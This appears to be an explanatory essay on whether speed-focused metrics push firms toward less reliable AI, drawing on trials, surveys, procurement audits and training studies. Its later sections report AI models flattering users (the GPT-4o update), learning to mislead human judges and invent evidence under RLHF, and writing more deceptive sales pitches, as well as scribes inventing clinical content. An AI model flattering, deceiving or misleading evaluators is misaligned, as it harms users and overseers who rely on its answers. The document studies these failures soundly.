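Even a small rise in the failure rate matters when the amount of work grows. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a month and 5% fail. If AI doubles the number of changes and 6% now fail, the team has 12 failures a month instead of five. DORA's (2026) guide to estimating the return on AI treats low instability as part of high performance. According to InfoQ (2026), the guide's sample calculation also uses a rise from 5% to 6%, and counts $344,000 in extra downtime as a cost. Those rates are assumed, but the calculation shows how a firm can subtract the cost of failures from the benefits of speed.

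Some companies have noticed the problem on their own. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify reviewed its quality controls after the number of merged changes more than doubled. It changed its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo bad releases. A failed release is usually easy to see. The likely difficulty for most firms is connecting failures with the AI tools they are assessing, which LeadDev's survey showed few do.

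### Office work

A small test by the British government is the closest match to the retailer's two assistants. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, covered a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel. The department gave out 1,000 licences from October to December 2024. It analysed diaries from 300 users, who recorded what they had used Copilot for and how long they thought the work would have taken without it.

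The department then gave similar tasks to six Copilot users and five colleagues without it. An analyst who didn't know which people had used Copilot scored the results for accuracy and quality, from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect).

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |
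| Making slides | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |

Copilot users made their slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides contained far more mistakes and scored worse for quality. A manager who looked only at time would misjudge the slides, though not the summaries. With so few people, a difference in skill between the two groups could explain any of these results. The department therefore treats the results as a supplement to the diaries.

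The diaries help to show which faults users notice. Users were satisfied with Copilot in only 54% of the cases where they used it for slides, so many had seen that something was wrong. For data analysis, they were satisfied in at least 74% of cases and recorded an average saving of 0.6 hours. But in the observed test, data analysis with Copilot was slower and less accurate. Errors in a spreadsheet are harder to spot than a messy slide because a wrong figure looks much like a right one.

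When asked whether they had seen false information presented as fact, 22% of users said yes and 43% said no. Most of the others didn't answer or weren't sure. The department points out that some users may not have recognised the errors.

The way the department counted hours saved also shows how easily a firm could inflate the figure. When users didn't use what Copilot had produced, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time they spent as a loss. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The department found no robust evidence that the remaining savings had made staff more productive, although it had collected little data on this.

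A larger government trial can't show whether faster output hides more errors, because it relied on users to judge quality. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave Copilot to 3,549 staff between October 2024 and March 2025, and DWP (2026) surveyed users and a comparison group. Markson (2026) reported in *Copilot trial* that users saved an average of 19 minutes a day and that 73% said the quality of their work had improved. These answers wouldn't show whether Copilot made as many unnoticed mistakes at DWP as it may have made in the other department's spreadsheets.

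An older experiment provides stronger evidence that good presentation can hide a wrong answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 Boston Consulting Group staff, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, the staff who used it finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher.

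The researchers also designed a business problem to mislead the model, with important clues in interview notes that contradicted a first reading of the figures. On this problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Graders still rated the GPT-4 group's written recommendations more highly, even among consultants who got the answer wrong. A client who could judge only the writing would therefore have preferred the group that was wrong more often. We can infer little from this result about how common such problems are, since the researchers chose this one for its difficulty, and a current model might solve it easily.

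### Where quality rose with speed

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), the best-known study of AI in customer support, found that speed and quality mostly improved together. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 human support agents as their firm gradually introduced an assistant, based on an early GPT model, that suggested replies during text chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average.

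Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. Customers were more polite and asked to speak to a manager less often. The most experienced and skilled agents, however, became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant probably gave weaker agents access to answers that the best agents already knew. Its suggestions may sometimes have replaced better replies that the best agents would have written themselves.

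This result counts against the idea that a higher ticket count usually hides worse service. But the firm had a person in every chat who could ignore a bad suggestion, unlike the retailer, whose assistants answer customers directly. The firm's quality measures also depended on what customers noticed at the time.

The British test of report summaries and the low revert rate for Codex fit the same encouraging pattern. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also mention controlled studies in which AI-assisted code had no significant increase in security flaws. Faster work isn't necessarily worse, and it can be better when the AI does the task well or when the person using it would otherwise have struggled.

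### What surveys of rework can show

Several surveys besides Workday's ask how much time people spend correcting AI output. One by Atlassian, which sells software for development teams, found that 26% of developers saved ten or more hours a week with AI in 2026, down from 68% a year earlier. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), only 28% said their work had noticeably less friction than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output.

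The drop from 68% to 26% does not prove that AI became less useful in a year in which the models improved. Developers may have become used to working with AI and forgotten how long the work took before. The two groups may also have differed. METR's trial is a reason not to put much confidence in either year's figure as a measure of hours.

Rework reflects only the errors that staff catch. A team that spends five hours a week correcting AI code may be using a worse model than a team that spends one hour, or it may be checking more carefully. A fall in rework could mean that the AI has improved or that staff are checking less. To tell which, a firm would need a separate count of the errors that staff missed, such as by having an expert recheck a random sample of finished work.

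### Where errors go unnoticed

Mistakes seem most likely to go unnoticed when checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it. To verify a spreadsheet analysis, a person may have to repeat much of it. Similarly, the consultants had to go back through the interviews to find the mistake. The faults in AI-assisted code are slow to appear for another reason, which is that a program that is hard to follow may cause no trouble until somebody has to change it.

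People may not check AI output even when checking is easy. If AI saves them eight minutes, they may not want to spend five of those on checking. The slides in the British test were short, and comparing them with the source material would probably have revealed many of the mistakes, but the mistakes remained.

The idea that errors pile up where a later team has to fix them is plausible but less well tested. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite work by Xu and others, who found that AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards and that most of this work fell to its experienced core developers. The engineering leaders in Atlassian's survey had a similar complaint. In both cases the person who gets credit for fast output may not be the one who repairs it. But these findings show only who does the repairs. A direct test would compare teams that maintain their own code with teams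 that hand it over, to see whether the first group lets fewer errors through.

There is even less evidence that novices are the main source of hidden errors. They know less, which makes mistakes harder to catch, but in the customer support study their quality improved the most, while the best agents' quality fell slightly. In the British trial's Excel test, the participants came from analysis, finance and delivery jobs and still did worse with Copilot. It probably matters more whether the AI or the user is better at the particular task. A novice can do better by copying an AI that knows more, while an expert can do worse by accepting a suggestion they should have checked.

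### Results that may be out of date

All the experiments and code studies described here used tools from 2025 or earlier. Even the newest, the analysis of written instructions published in 2026, used project records that ended in November 2025. Current models would probably make better slides, and METR's follow-up suggests that its original finding of a slowdown no longer holds. DORA's 2025 respondents also worked differently from many programmers today, since 61% had never let AI work in the background as an agent.

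The difficulty of estimating time saved should last longer, because people using a better model still can't see how long a task would have taken without it. But if AI now saves most programmers a great deal of time, they could overestimate the saving by less than before, or even underestimate it.

More recent data suggest that software teams have reduced some of the early damage. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from the testing company CircleCI, drew on more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. These runs build and test code whenever someone changes it. Early in the year, AI-written changes were often too large and broke the software. By August, the share of successful runs on the main version had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were fixing failures sooner despite running more checks. CircleCI sells this kind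 of testing, but the figures come from its system's records rather than users' opinions.

Most teams still weren't delivering software faster. The number of runs on unfinished changes had risen by 40% since the first quarter, as developers started more work than they could review and merge. Automated tests also find only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought to test for. The recovery therefore shows that fewer obviously broken changes were reaching the main version, but not how many subtler errors were getting through.

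## Whether buyers choose the less reliable system

A vendor can lose a contract over an error that no metric records if the buyer finds out about it some other way. The argument's third premise is that this seldom happens, and that firms buy and renew whichever system has the better numbers. Whether that is true depends on how much buyers can learn about a system's reliability and how much they care about it.

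### Markets where buyers can't judge quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't. His main example was used cars.

The same thing could happen in a hypothetical market for support assistants. A reliable assistant is worth $100 a month to a retailer and costs its vendor $70 to provide. An unreliable one is worth $40 and costs $30. Retailers can't tell them apart, so they won't pay more than the average value. If half the assistants on sale are reliable, the average is $70 and the vendors of reliable ones just break even. If only 40% are reliable, the average is $64, so those vendors lose money and leave, and the price falls to $40 or less. Retailers would pay $80 for an assistant they knew was reliable, but vendors can't prove that theirs are.

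In Akerlof's account of adverse selection, buyers know that they can't judge quality, so they offer less. A manager who trusts a weekly ticket count is misled, because the count makes the worse assistant look better, and might even pay extra for it.

*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion the year before. If distrust were driving good AI out of the market, as in Akerlof's market for lemons, companies would probably be reluctant to buy. Buyers could still be overrating what they are getting. Akerlof's model also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but most of the AI companies surveyed for *AlphaEval* had little confidence that a new model version improved their own product.

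How badly such a market works depends on when buyers can judge quality. Economists say buyers can judge a search good before they pay and an experience good only after using it, but may never be able to judge a credence good, such as a car repair that the mechanic says was necessary. An AI system can be all three at once. A retailer can see in a demonstration that an assistant replies within seconds, and after a month it knows whether the assistant often misreads order numbers. It may never hear about a customer who gave up on a refund because the assistant stated the wrong deadline. Buyers can therefore compare systems on speed more easily than on accuracy, even if they care more about accuracy.

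*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people struggle to verify the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using it. Pan and colleagues describe professional developers with the same difficulty, whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment. They learn about its mistakes only through later financial losses or delays for patients, whereas the developers of a coding agent can check its work by running the code.

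### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose when some of the AI systems on offer are unreliable. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could answer each question themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The researchers replaced all ten after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

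Without disclosure, 150 participants saw only the systems' names. Another 150 also saw an accuracy score for each system, which the researchers call partial disclosure. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which did well in testing despite being trained on poor data. The remaining 30 participants, for whom nine in ten systems were bad, saw both the score and the quality of the data. With this full disclosure, they could identify the good system with certainty.

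A sensible participant would never choose a system with a low score. With six bad systems, for example, six of the ten have high scores, and four of those six are good. Choosing among them gives the right answer (4 × 90% + 2 × 15%) / 6 = 65% of the time. The table compares this strategy with choosing at random. The researchers assumed, based on earlier studies, that people would get about 55% right by themselves.

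| Bad systems in ten | Right answers, choosing at random | Right answers, choosing among high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

If there are six bad systems, people should answer for themselves when they see only names and use AI when they see scores. If there are nine, they should avoid AI in both cases.

Participants who saw only names picked bad systems about as often as chance would predict. They were told after each decision whether the answer was right, but they learned little from this feedback. They overestimated the share of bad systems in the market where it was low, so they used AI too little there. In the markets where bad systems were common, they underestimated the share and used AI too much.

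Scores didn't change how often people used AI, but they helped people avoid the bad systems. Participants with scores got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, they still chose somewhat better systems, but their results were not clearly better.

Full disclosure raised the number of right answers by about 30%. Yet these participants handed only 58% of their decisions to a system they knew would be right 90% of the time, and so earned nearly a fifth less than they could have. They made the rest themselves, so this is evidence that people underuse good AI rather than choose worse AI. Erlei and colleagues suggest that some overrated their own judgement or wanted to stay in control. If firms behaved the same way, a reliable system might lose customers to existing methods rather than to a less reliable rival.

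The participants were individuals, though, and they earned about ten cents for each right answer. A company can try a product for months, ask the vendor's other customers about it and keep a supplier that does well. The study deliberately ruled out these options. Participants also had a direct reason to care about accuracy, since they were paid only for right answers. A manager whose bonus depends on closed tickets has less reason to read an accuracy score, however clearly the vendor displays it.

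### How Ontario bought medical scribes

A government purchase in Canada shows how a large buyer can give accuracy very little weight. An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved scribes that doctors and hospitals could buy, but they could still use others. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose the scribes on the list.

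Vendors first had to declare that their systems met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
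| Note templates, languages and related features | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |

Accuracy was worth 4% of the points and local presence 30%. A vendor needed 371 points, or 70%, to be approved, and Supply Ontario set no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor needed 73% of the other points to pass if it scored zero for accuracy and 69% if it got full marks, so the quality of the notes made almost no difference to who was approved. The approved vendors averaged 60% for accuracy, below the 70% needed overall.

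Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes for accuracy. All 20 approved systems made mistakes. Nine invented content, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

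These results may even overstate how well the systems perform. Vendors produced the notes without supervision and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor pointed out that they could have processed each recording several times. A vendor that did so could have submitted its best attempt, which would hide any inconsistency between runs.

The auditor recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. It also recommended live demonstrations, evidence of bias testing, yearly independent security reports and software that makes doctors confirm they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights, saying that its mandatory and scored criteria together gave accuracy, security and bias enough emphasis. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, to consider live demonstrations and to find out whether mandatory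 confirmation is feasible. The minimum scores are probably the most important change, because with heavier weights alone a vendor could still make up for bad notes with points for its location.

The mistakes arose in tests on simulated consultations, so they don't show that any patient was harmed. Doctors also objected that the auditor had overlooked their role in checking the notes. In Glauser (2026), *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Henry Li, an emergency physician, says that doctors are responsible for checking every note, as they were when they dictated notes for someone else to type. He also says that the tests date from 2024 and that models have improved a lot since. Another doctor, Nihal Haque, found that his AI scribe had written that a patient from Iran was from Iraq, and that a patient who had two drinks a week didn't drink. He corrected both errors immediately.

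Review is a useful safeguard, and the scribes have benefits. Glauser cites an American study of five medical centres in which doctors who used scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of patient care. But review probably catches wrong details better than missing ones, because the doctor has to remember what the scribe left out. Missing details were the most common fault in Ontario's tests. Doctors are most likely to miss them when they have several patients waiting and expected the scribe to save them time.

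Official approval may also make doctors less careful. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, two family doctors who use scribes write that physicians had been assured that approved systems met the province's requirements. They think Supply Ontario's worst failing was accepting vendors' reports about themselves without independent verification. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 had not supplied an independent security audit. Certification is a standard remedy for a market for lemons because it lets good sellers prove their quality, but it can't do this when it is based largely on the sellers' own statements, because bad sellers get certified too.

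The case is good evidence that a sophisticated buyer can neglect accuracy in a product where it matters a great deal, but not that productivity metrics cause this neglect. None of the criteria measured how much time a scribe saved, and price shared 28 points with the interface and training. Most of the points went to local presence, privacy and security, and the last two also protect patients. The auditor's figures cover only the approved vendors, so they can't show whether a more accurate scribe lost to a less accurate one.

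### What corporate buyers say they want

Companies often say they choose AI for reasons other than productivity figures. The investment firm Menlo Ventures asked organisations in 2024 why they had moved to a new language model. The most common answers, quoted by Willison (2024), were security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). These answers seem to count against the third premise, although "security and safety" may refer more to protecting data than to avoiding wrong answers.

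A less reassuring survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found that security and cost had become more important to chief information officers relative to accuracy and reliability. One buyer said that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now". If that is true, it makes sense to pay less attention to accuracy, just as airline passengers compare prices more than crash rates. But a buyer may think a model performs well enough only because nobody has found its mistakes.

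Buyers usually chose the leading models for prominent or critical applications, but often chose mainly on cost for simple or internal tasks. They used public benchmarks as a first filter, then ran their own trials and asked employees for feedback, which is more careful than relying on a weekly count of closed tickets.

Both investment firms have published figures that put their own investment ahead. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI. Tully and colleagues, who work for Menlo, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models in 2025, compared with 27% for OpenAI. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, found that OpenAI received about 56% of the spending in their survey. Both figures could be right, because Wang, Kahl and Xu surveyed only very large companies, while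 Menlo's estimate also covered start-ups. Wang, Kahl and Xu disclose the OpenAI stake and acknowledge that their 100 respondents were not a random sample.

Some findings support the third premise. Tully and colleagues surveyed 495 American decision-makers and report that most organisations list many possible uses for AI but concentrate on those that promise quick productivity gains or savings. Companies that begin to explore an AI product go ahead with the deal 47% of the time, compared with 25% for traditional software. Menlo thinks the prospect of immediate value lets buyers skip some of the usual procurement steps. The skipped steps may include some that would have revealed errors.

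Menlo's account of financial software comes closest to supporting the argument that buyers choose the less reliable system. Start-ups earned 91% of the revenue from AI applications for finance and operations. Tully and colleagues say that high demands for accuracy slowed down established companies such as Intuit, which gave start-ups an opportunity. That would mean faster companies won sales over more cautious ones. However, Menlo doesn't report that the start-ups' products make more mistakes, the revenue is still small, and Menlo has invested in one of the start-ups.

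Other findings suggest that people who see the errors have a growing say in what firms buy. Individual users, rather than executives, initiated 27% of spending on AI applications, almost four times the share for traditional software. Users can also change their opinion of a tool quickly once they try another. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which developers' willingness to recommend Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after they tried Cursor. The developers had presumably been content with Copilot until then, so customers may be satisfied only because they haven't used anything better.

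The newest models sell well, too. In the survey that Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, 75% of Anthropic's customers were using one of its two most advanced models at the time. OpenAI's customers used more of its older models, often because they had adopted those models early and found that they still "work well enough". But demand for capability is only indirect evidence of demand for reliability, because the results from Artificial Analysis showed that the most capable model doesn't always make the fewest mistakes.

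Many purchases seem to depend on neither productivity figures nor tested reliability. Among the large companies, 65% preferred to buy from an established supplier where they could, because they trusted it, its products fitted their existing systems and the purchase was simpler. An IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, described in Ivanova (2025), *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, found that 64% invested in some technologies before they clearly understood the value, for fear of falling behind.

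### Teams that test models themselves

Engineers' choices are stronger evidence than executives' survey answers. The engineers Pan and colleagues interviewed chose models by testing them, and 17 of the 20 teams used closed models from commercial developers. The teams could afford the most powerful models because running one cost very little compared with paying the doctors and senior engineers it supported.

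Two-thirds of the agents in the survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and most of the teams interviewed did not need an immediate reply. When respondents ranked their development priorities, 38% put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work. Compliance came first for 17%.

Some teams even preferred a familiar model to a better one. They had built their instructions and tests around one model's behaviour, and a newer model could break the whole process, so they kept the old one. They chose consistency over capability, which we would not expect from the third premise.

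Much of the reliability came from what the teams built around the model. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed steps that people had set out in advance. One agent diagnosed faults and wrote reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. A firm can therefore buy a model that makes mistakes and still run a fairly reliable service. This means the model's error rate may be a poor guide to how careful its buyer is.

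Only 39% of surveyed teams compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, such as existing software or staff. The rest may have found the best model for a job without establishing that an agent should do it. Trials on ordinary tasks may also fail to show how a model behaves when meeting a target would require breaking a rule.

Most companies don't do this testing, because they buy finished products. In Menlo's survey, firms had bought 76% of their AI applications instead of building them, and Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that over 90% were testing outside products for customer support. A manager who buys a support assistant usually leaves the choice of model to the vendor's engineers. Those engineers may test the model carefully, but they will test for whatever keeps their customers.

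### Klarna and the firms that changed course

The Swedish payments company Klarna judged AI by its output and later reconsidered. In February 2024 it announced that its support assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff. According to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, Klarna expected a $40 million improvement in profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and had led to "lower quality". The company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human.

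This is about as close as an executive has come to confirming the third premise. But the lower quality may not have meant wrong answers. Ivanova reports that the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found it "underwhelming", because it recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed him on to a person. He praised it for not making things up. In that respect, it was more like the retailer's cautious assistant B than its error-prone rival. Klarna seems to have overestimated how many people a limited system could replace, rather than chosen an unreliable one.

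The reversal was also much smaller than the headlines suggested. When Siemiatkowski gave the interview, Klarna had two of the new freelance agents, and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". March (2025) reported later that month, in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, that the assistant was doing the work of 800 people, up from 700. Siemiatkowski said AI often handled basic requests more efficiently, while customers with complex problems tended to be happier with a skilled person. In February 2026, Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 while revenue had grown by 104%.

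According to Huxiu, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 planned job cuts when calls to its staff rose after it introduced an AI support system. The bank could find its mistake with an ordinary metric, the number of calls, because customers called when the system failed them.

Such reversals may be fairly common. Huxiu also describes a survey by Careerminds, a career-transition firm, of 600 human resources staff who had been involved in layoffs. Of the firms that had cut jobs because of AI, more than half began rehiring within six months, and 35.6% had refilled over half of the jobs. The most common complaint was that AI needed more supervision than expected. In November, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) named Ford as another company bringing workers back.

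### Whether the correction comes in time

These cases show that firms respond to bad results, sometimes within months. They are weaker evidence that the market rewards reliable AI, because the firms mostly went back to using people instead of switching to a more accurate system. A vendor with a better assistant gains nothing if its potential customers no longer want to use assistants.

Klarna changed course about 15 months after its announcement. A similar delay would cost the retailer about $65,000, since assistant B was worth $4,310 a month more than A. Some losses can't be recovered. Customers who left may not come back, and Huxiu mentions a worker who was rehired at 40% less pay six weeks after an AI layoff.

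A poor choice of system also becomes harder to reverse over time. Companies told Wang and colleagues in 2025 that switching models had become more difficult as they gave agents longer tasks, because they had written pages of instructions for one model and would have to recheck everything with another. A firm that discovers errors in the first month can change supplier cheaply, but after two years it may decide, perhaps correctly, that living with the errors costs less than rebuilding the system.

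A firm reverses a decision only if it learns that the decision was bad, so correction works best for the errors that are easiest to notice. The Australian bank learned of its mistake from customers' calls, and Klarna presumably from complaints. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet or a missing line in a medical note may never produce a complaint, and such cases don't appear in articles about companies that changed their minds.

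### Paying less for a weaker model

A buyer who chooses the less reliable system may be getting good value. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much. A firm that buys Ergo knowing these figures isn't a victim of adverse selection, because nobody has hidden the difference from it.

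Whether Ergo is the better purchase depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose Opus costs $2 a task, so 100 tasks cost $200 with Opus and $20 with Ergo. Ergo saves $180 but fails 20 more tasks, so it is worth buying if each extra failure costs less than $9. A few minutes of an engineer's time would cost that much. Ergo may be the obvious choice for rough drafts that people can discard.

A firm with good automated tests can do better by combining the two systems. It can give all 100 tasks to Ergo for $20, then pass the 35 failures to Opus for another $70. The total is $90, less than half the price of using Opus for everything. If Opus can do every task that Ergo can, the firm still gets 85 successes.

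Without such tests, the firm wouldn't know which 35 tasks to pass on. It would pay $20, accept all of Ergo's work and have 35 faulty results instead of 15 with Opus. It would record the same number of completed tasks and a bill 90% lower.

One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed faced a similar choice. It adapted a free model to maintain its company's computer systems because a commercial one would have cost too much for the volume of work. It was also the only team that let its agent explore without constraints, though always in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic checks.

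## Whether the pressure changes the models

The argument's fourth premise is that what firms buy influences how developers train models and which versions they release. A firm might also make an AI agent less reliable without the developer's involvement, by giving it a target it can't meet honestly. The model itself would stay the same, and its behaviour could improve as soon as the firm changed the instructions.

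### Training on approval

Developers refine a model by having it write answers, scoring them and adjusting the model so that it produces more answers like the high-scoring ones. When the scores come from people, or from a second model trained to predict their ratings, researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose a support assistant gets 80% of its answers right. Users approve of 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 78%. Improving accuracy to 85% would raise approval to 81%. But if accuracy stayed at 80% and the wrong answers became convincing enough for users to approve of half of them, approval would reach 82%. Training that rewards only approval would slightly favour the second change, even if the developer wanted the first.

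User ratings probably helped make ChatGPT worse in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in the chatbot. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour.

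OpenAI's decision to release the update is even more relevant to the argument about metrics. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results. It released the update because users had approved of it, and later called this the wrong decision. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

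OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. This was much faster than Klarna's correction, perhaps because users could notice flattery in an ordinary conversation.

Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It promised to let these problems, and poor reliability in general, block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give more weight to what expert testers say. These commitments address the mistake directly, but OpenAI published them only a week after the update, before anyone could tell whether they would work.

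### Whether approval makes models more convincing than correct

OpenAI did not report whether the flattering version also gave more wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had tried to measure this kind of effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each program.

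Wen and colleagues found that the share of the model's programs that people approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, although the share that worked barely changed. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model sometimes invented supporting evidence, or wrote faulty programs that passed every test the students tried.

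These results are now weak evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs. They argue that the bugs prevented the model from learning to be right, so it is not surprising that it learned to be persuasive. When they fixed the bugs and reran one version of the reading task with a newer model, training greatly improved correctness. They did not rerun the programming task, but found that the original code had cut off about 35% of that task's prompts.

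Chandna and colleagues say they are not questioning the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Their correction may help explain when that incentive matters. If a model can raise its approval by getting more answers right, training on approval can make it more accurate. The danger is probably greatest when the work is too hard for the model and the people rating it can't tell when its answers are wrong.

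### Training to make sales

Sales are closer to a business metric than thumbs-up ratings are. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to sell electronics. The models wrote competing pitches for 1,024 real products, and another AI model played 20 customers who chose between the pitches. One training method used the pitches that most customers preferred. The other also taught the model to predict the customers' reasons.

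They then tested the models on another 1,024 products. They used another AI model, whose accuracy they had checked against human judgement, to find pitches that misrepresented the product. Before training, for example, one model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning what the case was made of. After training, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description had not mentioned.

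| Model and training | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou summarise this as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from differently trained versions of Llama, the first trained on preferred pitches and the second on pitches and reasons. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

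Qwen's results fit the idea of a trade-off less well. Its misleading pitches increased by a larger proportion than Llama's, but its sales barely rose. Further training may have made Qwen less careful regardless of how well the pitches it was trained on sold. Researchers could test this by training a third version on randomly chosen pitches, which El and Zou did not report doing.

They ran similar experiments with election campaigns and social media posts. When they trained the models to get more engagement on posts about news articles, one method raised the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%. With the same method, Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular. Across the three settings, harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, so the direction is fairly consistent, though the size of the change varies a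 lot.

A test with real people makes the sales result more relevant to business. Participants who were shown Llama's pitches from before and after training preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). A company that measured only sales would therefore have had good reason to adopt the trained model. The extra misleading pitches would have cost the company money only if customers returned the products or complained.

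### Scoring that rewards guessing

Many tests of knowledge can encourage wrong answers because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of doubt. Even a model that is only 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, and nothing by declining to answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this scoring helps explain why language models state falsehoods confidently, since developers want their models to do well on these tests.

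Deducting points for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs *p* points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right, *c*, is high enough:

*c* > *p* / (1 + *p*)

With a one-point deduction for wrong answers, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With a three-point deduction, it should be more than 75% sure. The size of the deduction can also change which model looks best. On the October 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon if the deduction is less than about half a point, and loses to it if the deduction is larger.

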